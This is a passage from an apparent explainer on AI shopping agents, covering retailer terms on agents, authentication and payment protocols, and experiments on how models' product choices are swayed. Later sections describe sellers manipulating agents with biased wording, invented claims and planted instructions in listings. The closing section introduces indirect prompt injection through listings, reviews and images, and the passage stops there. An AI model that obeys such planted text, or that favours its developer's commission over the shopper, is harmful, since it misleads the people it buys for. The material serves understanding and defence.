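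Target explicitly treats what an agent does for a customer as the customer's own act, according to SlashGear, which found no equally direct statement in Wayfair's terms. The customer's bank may not help either because, as 虎嗅网 notes, it may regard an agent's mistaken purchase as one the customer authorised. Walmart's spending limits would cap the loss on such a purchase but would not determine who bears it.

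These rules make sense when the shopper chose a careless agent or gave it poor instructions. They are harder to defend when the developer or a false listing is at fault, because the shopper can neither inspect the model nor remove the listing. Whether the shopper can recover the money from the developer depends on the developer's terms.

Amazon can also close an account, cancel orders or refuse service at its sole discretion. ConductAtlas reports that since the August 2026 revision, a customer who disputes such a decision must first negotiate for 60 days and then go to individual arbitration, with an exception for small claims courts. Customers also give up the right to class actions. Few people would go through arbitration over a small purchase, so most of these penalties will probably go unchallenged.

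### Who has agreed to the terms

Amazon addresses the section of its terms on agents to anyone who uses, allows, enables or causes the deployment of an agent. That includes Meta and Perplexity as well as their customers, but the section binds only those who have accepted the terms.

Account holders have normally accepted the retailer's terms, so a shopper who sends an agent to Amazon is responsible for its compliance with the labelling rule. But only the developer can change the user-agent string, and most shoppers don't know what label their agent sends.

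Walmart's gateway has a legal advantage over rules on a web page because Walmart can require each developer to accept its terms before letting an agent in. In some purchases, neither the shopper nor the developer has agreed to the retailer's terms. For example, a shopper might use an agent to check out as a guest at a small shop that never displayed its terms and has never dealt with the agent's developer. The shop can turn the agent away, but it would struggle to sue anyone for breach of contract.

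Third-party sellers are covered by a different contract. Under Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026*, automated software and AI agents must identify themselves, follow a new Agent Policy and stop on request. Sellers accept these terms by continuing to sell. Several asked in Amazon's forum what counted as an agent. One used software to collect pending orders and send back tracking numbers, and another used a service that claims refunds from Amazon. PPC Land found no answer in the notice. If Amazon applies the broad definition from its terms for shoppers, both tools could count as agents, even if they don't use a language model.

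### Access by agreement

eBay can exempt an agent from its ban, and OpenAI's is the usual example. EMARKETER inferred that the ban "presumably" left out OpenAI, because eBay had been trying out its Operator agent. Shopifreaks' *eBay bans unapproved agentic shopping bots from its platform* (2026) stated more firmly that eBay permits OpenAI's bots. Neither describes the terms of the permission. OpenAI had already merged Operator into ChatGPT Agent in 2025, so the trial is weak evidence of what eBay allows now.

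Walmart (2025) announced that customers would be able to buy its goods inside ChatGPT, an arrangement it later replaced with its own assistant. OpenAI charged businesses a fee on such purchases, but Walmart didn't disclose what it paid, according to Parameter's *Walmart Partners with OpenAI to Enable ChatGPT Shopping Feature*. Such fees may become normal. In one PYMNTS study, 80% of merchants expected to pay a fee or commission on sales made through agents.

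Under its agreement with Google, Walmart can still use its customer data when people shop through Gemini, Google's chatbot. If shoppers link their Walmart accounts to Gemini, Walmart recommends further items based on what they have bought online and in its shops (Walmart, 2026). It can also combine a Gemini order with goods already in the shopper's Walmart basket. These features recover some of the add-on sales that a retailer risks losing when an agent does the shopping. The announcement doesn't make clear how much of the purchase history Google can see or keep.

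*Building Responsible AI Agents*, by the law firm Fenwick, recommends that agents identify themselves and respect robots.txt. It warns that a platform may still challenge an agent's access to an account even when the account holder has authorised it, and suggests that developers consider a formal licence or partnership instead. Meta can negotiate with dozens of retailers at once, but retailers may not reply to a start-up with a few thousand users.

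### Protection for buyers and sellers, or for large platforms

Many eBay listings offer a single item, which software can buy before a person has finished reading the listing. MediaPost's *eBay Blocks Third-Party Agentic Agents, Looks For New Attribution Models* describes eBay's ban on third-party agents as a way to stop bots from outpacing human buyers and from scalping (buying scarce goods to resell at a higher price). Sellers also have a reason to want human review, because they have to deal with the return if an agent misses a detail in the listing. Requiring agents to identify themselves also helps a retailer trace a bad order to the software that placed it.

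Critics see the same terms as a way for large platforms to protect their position. Neil Saunders, a retail analyst at GlobalData, believes Amazon is guarding a closed ecosystem and worries about its advertising, according to 虎嗅网. Greg Buzek of the research firm IHL Group thought Amazon feared gradually losing knowledge about its customers more than losing any single order. PPC Land points to an imbalance in which Amazon keeps adding agents of its own while it has the power to cut off everyone else's.

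The two accounts apply to different parts of the terms. Rules on disclosure and human review protect buyers and sellers no matter who makes the agent. An unlimited right to refuse an agent that follows those rules is harder to justify as protection. Quantity limits can restrain scalpers, and an approval step can catch mistaken orders, without excluding every agent that lacks permission. Amazon's section on agents contains no criteria for refusal, no notice period and no appeal, so a developer that labels its agent honestly has no assurance of access.

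Amazon has refused Meta, which is larger than most of the retailers involved, so size alone doesn't explain which developers get access. But Meta can offer its users other shops while it negotiates, while a small developer refused by both Amazon and eBay may have few products left to offer. Home Depot would treat large and small developers alike if it admitted every agent that met its condition. Its talks with Meta suggest that it is working out the details with one large developer first.

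## How permitted agents identify themselves and buy

A retailer that admits only some agents may want proof of which software is making a request, which customer it acts for, and what that customer authorised it to buy. Proof of one doesn't establish the others. For example, Muse might act for a real customer but try to buy a kettle that the customer never asked for. Even if the customer did ask for the kettle, the request might come from software the shop doesn't recognise.

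A user-agent string proves none of this, because any program can send any string. When a shop receives a customer's password, it can't tell whether the customer, an agent or a thief entered it, and the password sets no spending limit. Payment companies, AI developers and internet engineers have therefore designed stronger proofs based on digital signatures, and Walmart has built controls for agents into its customers' accounts.

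### Signing each request

A digital signature uses a pair of linked numbers called keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The owner's software combines the private key with a message to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, but can't use that key to sign anything. The check fails if even one character of the message changes after signing.

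Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for signing web requests in this way. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. When an agent opens a kettle page, the exchange works like this:

1. Before any visit, the developer creates a key pair and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
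2. The agent's software lists the parts of the request it will sign. These must include the shop's domain name or the full address of the page, the address where the shop can find the public key, the time of signing and an expiry time.
3. The software computes the signature with the private key and sends it with the request.
4. The shop, or a security company working for it, fetches the public key from the stated address and keeps a copy for later visits.
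5. The shop checks the signature against the request it actually received. If they match, it applies its own rules to that agent, for example by admitting it or limiting how many pages it may open.

A shop identifies an agent by the address of its public key, so a developer can replace an old key and the shop will still recognize the agent. The shop has to check that the key belongs to the address named in the request. If it only checked that the key was on a list of keys it had seen, an impostor with a key on that list could name Muse's address and pass as Muse.

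Some agents built on Chrome's software send Chrome's label so that pages display properly, which makes them look like ordinary browsers. With Web Bot Auth, they could keep that label and identify themselves separately with a signature, though Amazon's terms would still require the agent's name in the label.

Signing is easiest for an agent that runs on the developer's servers, because the private key can stay there. If a developer put the same key into every copy of a browser, someone would soon extract it, so an agent on a shopper's laptop would need its own key or have to get each signature from the developer's server.

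### Preventing reuse of a signature

Someone who obtains a signed request can send it again. If the agent signed only the required minimum, the thief could also attach the signature to a different request to the same shop, such as an order, until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, which could still give a thief most of a day. An agent can limit this reuse by also signing the exact page and the type of request. Signing the contents of a form, such as the quantity in an order, takes a further step, which the draft makes optional.

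To stop a thief from reusing an exact copy of a request, the agent can add a nonce, a random value it uses only once. The shop records each nonce and refuses any later request that repeats it. The draft doesn't require nonces, but a shop can refuse a request and ask for a new signature that contains one. TinyFish, which sells software for web agents, pointed out in August 2026 that whether a shop refuses a copied request depends on the records it chooses to keep. A large shop has to share those records among its servers, or a thief could send the copy to one that hasn't seen the original.

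Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, adapts Web Bot Auth to shopping and limits the reuse of signatures more strictly. A developer registers its agent with Visa, which approves the agent and publishes its public key. Each signature covers the shop's domain and the specific page, expires after a few minutes and includes a nonce. It also carries a tag showing whether the agent is browsing or paying.

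Web Bot Auth identifies only the software. According to TinyFish, the working group's charter excludes authenticating an agent's user and defining a vocabulary for describing a bot's purpose. The same key could therefore sign requests for a crawler copying the catalogue and for thousands of individual shoppers. Visa's protocol lets an agent attach signed payment details and signed customer details, which the shop can match with an existing account. These details carry the same nonce as the request, so a thief can't attach them to a different request. But recognising the customer and the card doesn't prove that the customer agreed to buy a particular item at a particular price.

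### Signing permission to buy one kettle

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with the shopper's permission. Google published it in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 companies, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. Its term for a signed permission is "mandate". If the shopper is present at checkout, the shop signs the final basket and the shopper then approves it.

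The harder case is a purchase made while the shopper is away. Suppose a shopper wants an agent to buy one kettle for at most $40 this week without asking again. In the design Google first published, the purchase would work roughly as follows:

1. The agent turns the request into a list of terms: one electric kettle, no more than $40 including delivery, from any of three named shops, by Sunday.
2. The shopper's phone displays the terms. The shopper approves them with a fingerprint or PIN, and the phone signs them with a private key that the agent can't use.
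3. On Wednesday the agent finds a kettle for $35 plus $3 for delivery. The shop signs an offer that names the item, the total and the shop itself.
4. The agent presents the shopper's mandate together with the shop's offer. The shop or a payment company checks both signatures and compares the offer with the terms.
5. The company that holds the shopper's card details releases payment for that order. Another signed record tells the shopper's bank that an agent made the purchase and that the shopper wasn't present.

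If the agent changed the limit from $40 to $400, the shopper's signature would no longer be valid. A $44 kettle would fail the comparison in step 4. But a second $38 kettle would pass unless the company making the check had recorded the first purchase. EMARKETER's *Walmart’s OnePay integrates with Google’s agentic protocol* reported that OnePay, a financial services company backed by Walmart, had adopted AP2. OnePay is to help Google's agents define a user's spending limits, the permitted merchants and controls on reuse.

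The mandate is also useful evidence in a dispute. If the shopper denies authorising any purchase, the bank can check the signed terms. If the agent paid $44, the terms show that someone failed to enforce the limit. But the shopper has to read the terms carefully before approving them. If the agent wrote "$400" by mistake and the shopper didn't notice, the signature would count against the shopper.

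A mandate protects the buyer much less against a poor product. Software can compare $38 with $40 exactly, but a kettle that leaks after a week still satisfies "one electric kettle".

### Two protocols for placing orders

An agent that has proved its identity and permission still needs a way to request a shop's delivery charge or add a kettle to the basket. Without a common format, developers have to write separate software for each shop's interface. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) and the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) each define a set of messages that any shop and agent can use.

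In ACP, the shop supplies the agent with a product feed that describes the kettle. The agent sends the item number and the delivery address, and the shop returns the tax, the delivery options and the total. Once the shopper confirms, the agent sends a payment token that works only at that shop and only up to an agreed amount. The shop charges the token and treats the order as its own sale, so it also handles delivery and returns.

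UCP has a similar checkout, but the agent first reads a file on the shop's website that lists the functions the shop supports. A shopper can also link an existing account with the shop, and the checkout can include an AP2 mandate.

| | ACP | UCP |
|---|---|---|
| Original backers | OpenAI and Stripe | Google and Shopify, with Etsy, Target, Walmart and Wayfair |
| Published | September 2025 | January 2026 |
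| What it standardises | Product feeds, checkout, payment tokens | Listing a shop's functions, checkout, account linking, order tracking |
| First main use | Instant Checkout in ChatGPT | Checkout in Google's AI search and Gemini |

A shop can support both Instant Checkout and shopping through Gemini. Three months after announcing sales through Instant Checkout, Walmart joined Google's parent company, Alphabet, in a plan for shopping through Gemini (Kang, 2026, *Walmart teams with Alphabet for AI-assisted shopping on Gemini*).

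OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout in March 2026, but ACP survived because other checkouts can use the same messages. By late November, browser agents had overtaken both protocols in Forter's count. Shops don't have to prepare anything for browser agents, but they need accurate, structured product data to use a protocol. PYMNTS reported that only 15% of merchants had product data ready for agents to read.

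### Walmart's Agent Gateway and Agent Profiles

Walmart announced its own system for agents on 21 October 2026. According to Rijo, it had found two problems with agents that use its ordinary website. The agents sign in with the customer's login, so the order history doesn't show which purchases they made. They also have to follow steps designed for people, which is slow and sometimes leaves them stuck.

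The invitation-only Agent Gateway connects approved agents directly to the systems of Walmart and its warehouse chain, Sam's Club. KSL's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* named ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse as examples of assistants that could connect.

When a shopper asks Muse for a kettle, Muse sends the request to Walmart, which returns suitable products and helps fill the basket, according to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ агент Muse взявся обслуговувати Чорну п'ятницю Walmart*. Sparky handles the search. Muse doesn't receive the customer's purchase history, but EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026) reported that an agent may still be able to find items the customer usually buys.

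An Agent Profile is a separate section of a customer's Walmart account for one agent. KBY Technologies' *Walmart Meta Muse AI Shopping* describes how a customer sets one up. Muse sends the customer to Walmart to sign in and then back to the conversation. The first time the customer adds something to the basket, they set up the profile and choose a spending limit. Because the customer signs in with Walmart directly, Muse doesn't need to store their password. Password storage was one of Amazon's objections to Muse.

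Customers approve every order unless they choose to let the agent buy within a limit. Walmart gave $50, $100 and $200 as example limits, and Walmart can still ask for approval when an order is below the limit. Rijo noted that Walmart hadn't said whether the limit applies to each order, each day or each month. If a $50 limit applies to each order, an agent could spend $200 by buying five $40 kettles separately, whereas a $50 monthly limit would stop it after the first kettle.

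A spending limit is also less specific than a mandate to buy one kettle. An agent with a $50 limit could buy a toaster instead, although Walmart's terms forbid agents from going beyond what the shopper intends.

The customer pays with a card already saved in the Walmart account. The agent never receives the card details and can't add or change a payment method. It sees the same prices a person would. The customer can review the agent's purchases separately and delete its profile at any time. Profiles are open to every account holder, with or without a paid Walmart+ membership.

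Agent Profiles launched in November, as Walmart had planned, with Muse as the first agent. Walmart said others would follow. KBY Technologies, citing The Verge, gave the launch date as Monday 23 November. Walmart had told The Verge that the launch would slip to the 24th, then said it would go ahead on the 23rd. In its own press release, dated 24 November and carried by Targeted News Service, Walmart invited customers to start shopping its Black Friday deals through Muse that day.

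### What a verified agent can still get wrong

A valid signature doesn't show who operates an agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request, as Meunier and Major themselves point out. A mandate or an Agent Profile can show whether the agent had permission, but not whether it chose well.

Suppose a seller falsely lists a half-litre kettle as holding 1.7 litres, and a verified agent buys it for $38. The agent's signature is genuine, the shopper authorised a kettle and the price is within the $40 limit. Every check succeeds, and the shopper gets the wrong kettle. The limit caps the loss. Asking the shopper to approve the order might not help, because the agent's summary would probably repeat the false capacity.

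An agent can also put its developer's interests ahead of the shopper's. If two kettles each cost $38 and the developer earns a commission on one of them, neither the signature nor the mandate shows whether the commission influenced the choice. The developer may also profit from what the shopper tells the agent. Walmart limits what it gives Muse, but KBY Technologies notes that the agent's own privacy policy covers the information it receives. According to AiSeek's *Walmart opens Black Friday shopping through Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026), Meta says that Muse runs in a separate virtual machine for each user, which it doesn't share with its advertising system. Walmart can't confirm this through its own controls.

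The retailer influences the choice too. Manic (2026) observed in *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* that Walmart decides which products Muse can choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how Walmart ranks them. If Walmart leaves the best kettle under $40 off the list, even an agent that serves only its user can't pick it. A browser agent also depends on the shop's ranking, but it can change the filters, open more pages of results and see which products are advertisements.

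Identification doesn't settle the dispute over access, because a developer still has a reason to hide its agent from a shop that blocks agents that identify themselves.

### Whether registration gives large firms too much power

If shops start to require registration, the firms that keep the registers could decide which agents can use them. A student who writes a legitimate agent to find cheap kettles might get neither Visa's approval nor an invitation from Walmart. These firms also have their own commercial interests, since Visa earns money from card payments and Walmart competes with the other shops an agent might recommend.

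The firms that check signatures could become just as powerful. One security company can check them for thousands of shops, many of which will never change the default settings. TinyFish reported that one network provider planned a default for newly added domains that would block agents on pages with advertisements from 15 September 2026.

A signature doesn't need a central register. Meunier and Major designed Web Bot Auth so that an agent and a website need no earlier relationship. The student could create a key pair and publish the public key on a personal website at almost no cost. Buying a dedicated block of internet addresses to identify the agent would cost much more, and agreeing a separate password with every shop would be impractical.

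*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) is a related proposal that would let developers describe their agents without asking anyone's permission. The developer would state the agent's identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect in a file. The registry in the title lists the fields such a file can contain, not approved agents. Kirazci works at Amazon.

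This answers the objection to signatures but not the one to registers. Web Bot Auth lets the student's agent identify itself, but shops don't have to admit it. They also have little reason to trust a new address, because a fraudster whose address has a bad record can switch to a new one. Shops will therefore tend to favour agents approved by a company they know, and large firms are best placed to give that approval. Visa's checks may well keep out some fraudulent agents, but they also make entry harder for honest newcomers.

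A shop could lower that hurdle by giving access in stages. It might let any signed agent read a limited number of public pages, then allow small orders, and raise the limits as the agent completes more orders without fraud. Walmart's gateway does not currently offer staged access, so a developer without an invitation has to use the ordinary website.

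## What sways an agent's choice, and how sellers write for it

Identity checks and spending limits leave the choice of product to the agent's language model. Even when every listing is honest, an agent may pick a worse kettle because of where it appears on the page or how its title is worded. Researchers study this in mock shops, where they change one detail at a time and record what the agent buys.

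### A mock shop with shuffled products

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a shop that shows eight products on one page, in two rows of four. They took listings in eight categories from Amazon, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. The agent's software takes a screenshot, and the model buys one product for a typical person with no stated requirements. The shop has no separate product pages, so the experiment tests the agent's choice and not its skill at browsing.

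The main tests used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models often made different choices from the same eight products. Claude chose one Fitbit watch in 45% of trials, while the other two chose it in about 25%. Some products had no sales, including the Amazon Basics and Arrow staplers.

To find out what drove these choices, the researchers made 500 versions of the page for each category, shuffling the products' positions and randomly changing their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also randomly assigned three labels: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (an endorsement by the shop) and a low-stock warning. Because the labels were random, better quality can't explain why products with a given label sold more.

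### Turning an effect into a market share

Allouah and colleagues analysed the results with a conditional logit, a standard economic model of choices from a list. It gives each product a score *V*, which adds up the effects of its position, labels, price, rating, reviews and general appeal. The chance that the agent picks the first of eight products is

*P*₁ = exp(*V*₁) / (exp(*V*₁) + exp(*V*₂) + … + exp(*V*₈))

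Adding *b* to a product's score multiplies its odds by exp(*b*). The odds are the chance that the agent picks the product divided by the chance that it doesn't.

Suppose GPT-4.1 picks a certain kettle 10% of the time, which gives it odds of 0.111 (0.1 / 0.9). The estimated effect of the rating on GPT-4.1 is 8.3 per star, so an extra tenth of a star adds 0.83 to the kettle's score and multiplies its odds by about 2.29, to 0.255. GPT-4.1 would then pick the kettle 20.3% of the time (0.255 / 1.255), roughly doubling its sales in a shop where GPT-4.1 made every purchase.

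The table applies the same calculation to other changes. Each figure is the new share of a product that started at 10%.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
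| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The low-stock warning slightly reduced sales with Gemini and had no clear effect on the others.

Position mattered too. Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini all favoured the top row, but each favoured a different place in it. If all eight products were identical, an unbiased agent would choose each place on the page 12.5% of the time. By the study's estimates, GPT-4.1 would choose the top left corner 37% of the time, Claude would choose the second place in the top row 27% of the time, and Gemini would choose the third 20% of the time. Claude would choose the bottom right corner only 4.5% of the time.

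A sponsored product can still gain overall if the payment moves it from the bottom row to the top. That move more than triples the odds that Claude chooses the product, while the sponsored label cuts them by about an eighth. Retailers could therefore still earn advertising income from agent shopping by selling higher positions.

### Clear instructions and structured lists

Telling the models to ignore position barely changed its effect on Claude and GPT-4.1 and only partly reduced it for Gemini. But when the researchers told the models that the shopper was price sensitive, price counted between three and six times as much, and the "Overall Pick" label lost nearly all its effect on Claude and GPT-4.1. The model's biases have much less influence when a shopper asks for the cheapest kettle that holds 1.5 litres than when they ask for a good kettle.

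An agent interface doesn't remove these effects. Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a text list of labelled fields, much like the data an interface would supply. Among identical products, Claude was about seven times as likely to choose the first as the last. "Overall Pick" had an even stronger effect than before, raising a 10% share to between 56% and 73%, depending on the model.

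### Changes from one model version to the next

Newer models make some mistakes less often. In one test, eight products were identical except that one cost 1% less. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper one in 64% of trials, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 21% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 0.5%. GPT-4o failed in 26% and its successor GPT-4.1 in 9%. In some explanations, the models attributed the lower price to a display error.

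Newer models did not always do better, though. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 3.7 missed it in 7% of trials and the newer Claude Sonnet 4 missed it in 29%.

When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release during the study, the researchers repeated some trials with the same products and prices. One Fitbit watch lost 25 percentage points of market share, and the model's slight preference for the bottom row became a clear preference for the top. A seller could lose a quarter of the agent-made sales in its category after such an update, even if its product, price and rivals stayed the same.

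### How people compare

Unlike Allouah and colleagues' study, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested human shoppers as well as agents. In more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, including GPT-5, an agent chose between two products open in separate browser tabs. Thirty people each made 50 choices from the same set.

Seeing a product first made people 4 percentage points more likely to choose it. A higher rating added 5 points, a lower price 9.4, and a sales message such as "best seller" 9.9. The effects on agents were often three to ten times as large, and the largest exceeded 90 points.

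A strong response can be reasonable. If a shopper has expressed no preference, always taking the better-rated of two similar kettles is a sensible rule, and the human participants may just have paid less attention. A choice that depends on which tab the agent read first is harder to defend.

### What has changed in newer models

Position seems to affect newer models' choices less when they can see every option at once. In the tests reported in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), reordering the options changed Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by only one or two points. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that most models chose almost evenly across a randomly ordered list, and that people showed more position bias than the models did. Cherep and colleagues found the opposite a year earlier.

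Order may still matter when an agent has to search. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, questions about fictional people and events. When the prompt contained all the evidence, its order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. In a second test, the models had to search for and open documents within a limit of three actions. Putting a misleading document first in the results raised the rate of wrong answers in nine models, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points.

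This is partly because agents don't open every document. Claude Opus 5 never gave the misleading answer after opening the correct document, but gave it in 43% of the trials in which it hadn't opened that document. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the misleading answer in 69% of trials even after opening the correct document. The test didn't involve shopping, and three actions is a tight limit, but a browser agent that opens a few results from a long page is in a similar position. A chatbot comparing a short list already has all the evidence.

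Newer models have improved at noticing small price differences and at ignoring a product's position on a single page. None of these later studies repeated the mock-shop experiment, so the size of the improvement there is unknown. Claims of popularity still sway agents. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, a claim that a product had sold more than 50,000 units cut accuracy on shopping tasks by 18.5% to 24.5%, depending on the model.

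### What one sentence is worth

A third-party seller can add a sentence to its listing, though it can't choose its place on the page or award itself "Overall Pick". To measure what such a sentence is worth, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (*A Cue's Hidden Price*, 2026) showed models two closely matched products, one with an extra sentence, and raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time.

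When prices were equal, the models chose products with each of six kinds of wording in at least 95% of trials. But the price increase that cancelled the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, depending on the wording. On a $40 kettle, that would be 64 cents to $8.56. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which are now old, so the amounts may differ for current agents.

Wording can also outweigh a well-known brand name. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) compared one real skincare brand with nine invented ones. When all ten products had the same specifications, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. With a rating lead of less than a tenth of a star, an invented brand was recommended half the time.

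Chu and Hou then kept the specifications equal and added sales language to an invented brand's description. When the description cited made-up clinical evidence, agents chose the invented brand over the real one in 73% of trials, about the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars or a 15% discount. With scarcity warnings, they chose it in only 12%. More forceful wording could backfire. Claude chose the invented brand in 55% of trials with clinical claims, but in only 9% when those claims were worded aggressively.

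### Letting an AI rewrite the listing

A seller that knows none of this can still ask a language model to rewrite its listing. Allouah and colleagues tested this in their mock shop. They recorded what each buying agent chose in 200 trials, with the eight products shuffled each time, then picked one product at random from those that had sold at least once. GPT-4.1, acting for that product's seller, received a screenshot of the page, the product's features and every competitor's sales. It had to suggest a better title without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. The researchers changed only that title and ran the same 200 shuffles again.

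The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the 24 combinations of category and buyer, six showed gains of 9 to 24 points. The other 18 showed no statistically significant change, although 200 trials are too few to detect a gain of a few points reliably.

With a new title, a desk mat gained 21.8 points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer. The title called the mat "Large" and moved the material and the words "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" towards the front. The mat gained about 5 points with Claude and 2 points with Gemini, though the Gemini gain could have been chance.

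GPT-4.1 wrote the titles and responded most strongly to them, but the differences between the three averages are small enough to be chance, so this is weak evidence that it favours its own writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which re-analysed earlier tests of older models, found that models favoured model-written text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own.

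Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *E-GEO*, tested rewriting on a larger scale. They matched 13,746 shopping requests with ten Amazon listings each and had five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rank the listings before and after one was rewritten. Listings that GPT-5 rewrote from a one-sentence instruction rose by about half a place on average. Rewriting in an advertising style lowered listings by 1.2 to 2.3 places.

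The researchers also used software to improve the rewriting instructions step by step, starting from fifteen different styles. They ended up with similar instructions, which were to keep the facts, use words that buyers were likely to use and make the text easy to scan. Three volunteers compared 100 rewrites from one of these instructions with the original listings and scored them 91 out of 100 for faithfulness on average, so a few details had probably changed.

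This doesn't prove that honesty benefits sellers. The ranking models were instructed to mark down misleading listings, and GPT-5 and Claude caught most of the obvious manipulation. But they could judge only the text they were given, because they had no way to check a claim against the product.

### Three listings for one kettle

Suppose a seller's kettle holds 1.7 litres and has sold 12,000 units, of which buyers returned one in ten. The seller could describe it in three ways:

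1. "Electric kettle, 1.7 litres, 1,500 watts, stainless steel. Switches off when the water boils."
2. "The kettle 12,000 customers chose. Nine out of ten buyers keep it."
3. "Two-litre kettle, rated safest in its class by an independent laboratory."

The first is clear description. Each fact helps an agent decide whether the kettle suits the shopper, and the desk-mat experiment suggests that putting such facts first can increase sales.

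The second is persuasion. Both sentences are true but give little information about the kettle, and the seller has chosen the flattering form of the return rate. Buecheler and colleagues tested almost the same wording, describing one product as kept by nine buyers in ten and the other as returned by one in ten, which are two ways of stating the same fact. The flattering version was worth one of the largest price increases they measured.

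The third is deception, because the kettle doesn't hold two litres and no laboratory tested it. It is also poisoned product data.

Real listings often fall between these versions. Chu and Hou separate genuine endorsements from invented ones and place vague, unsourced phrases such as "clinically proven" in a grey area between them. The claim that "experts recommend" a kettle also belongs there unless the seller names the experts. A seller can also copy the shopper's likely request and call its product the best kettle under $40. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) points out that models favour text that closely matches the request, and that ordinary search engine advice encourages sellers to write that way.

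A practical way to judge a listing is to ask whether it would leave the shopper believing something false. Someone has to check the claim to find out, because a real laboratory test and an invented one can read exactly the same.

### Why sellers may all optimise and gain nothing

Nestaas and colleagues argue that planted instructions put sellers in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if none had. The researchers put four competing products on web pages, some with planted instructions, and asked two AI search engines, Bing and Perplexity, to recommend one. A seller gained by adding instructions no matter how many others already had. But as more sellers did so, every product was recommended less often, partly because Claude 3 Opus, running in Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything.

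Chu and Hou found a similar pattern with text that reads like ordinary advertising but makes invented clinical claims. The real brand kept a neutral description while a growing number of the nine invented brands added the claims. Once one invented brand had added them, those that hadn't received no recommendations. The last column therefore divides the real brand's loss among the brands that made the claims.

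| Invented brands making the claims | Real brand's share | Average share of each brand making the claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | — |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

Once every invented brand made the same kind of claim, the claim no longer set any of them apart, and the models mostly went back to choosing the familiar brand. The nine brands were no worse off than before, because they had started with nothing.

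The dilemma is clearer among sellers that start out equal. Suppose four sellers of similar kettles split 10,000 orders equally and make $3 on each order, so each seller earns $7,500. If all four spend $500 on optimising their listings and their shares stay the same, each earns $7,000. A seller that doesn't optimise saves $500 but could lose most of its orders. Some sellers would stop if optimising were expensive, but an AI rewrite costs very little.

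*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of this research, warns that experiments that change one listing can't predict what happens when every seller does the same. The gains in the mock shop and in Bagga and colleagues' tests therefore apply to a seller who optimises before competitors do. The survey recommends repeating such tests with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of listings optimised.

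### What could break the pattern

Whether shoppers benefit depends on which kind of text sways agents. If every kettle seller states the capacity and wattage clearly, sellers may not gain any market share, but agents can compare the kettles properly and shoppers get better ones. If invented laboratory tests sway agents, sellers bear the cost and shoppers get worse kettles.

A retailer or agent developer can influence how sellers write by choosing what to reward. In the simulations in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026), a platform gave more visibility to facts that a source supported and less to suspected manipulation. The competing writers then added more substance, and the answers improved. This approach depends on having a source to check against. A retailer could measure a kettle's capacity in its warehouse, but "great for busy mornings" would be much harder to verify.

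Making manipulation fail more often may not be enough to deter sellers. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models competition between sellers as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In that model, capping how often manipulation succeeds does little to reduce the temptation to try it. The paper's proposed remedies include reputation systems that reward sellers for long-term good behaviour. Such systems are less of a deterrent to marketplace sellers that can open new accounts.

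## How third parties poison listings, reviews and images

A seller can poison its product data just by making a false claim, such as inventing a laboratory test for a kettle. Sellers and reviewers can also write text addressed to the shopping agent, or upload a photograph that a model misidentifies.

The attacker is either a third-party seller, who controls only its own listings, or a reviewer, who controls only the text and star rating of one review. Some published studies give the attacker more access, so their results apply less well to ordinary marketplaces.

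### Planted instructions, false claims and altered pictures

A planted instruction is an indirect prompt injection in a listing or review. The attacker needs a text field that agents read and a model that treats the text as a request from the shopper, developer or shop. Wording that works on one model may fail on another, so the attacker benefits from testing it first.

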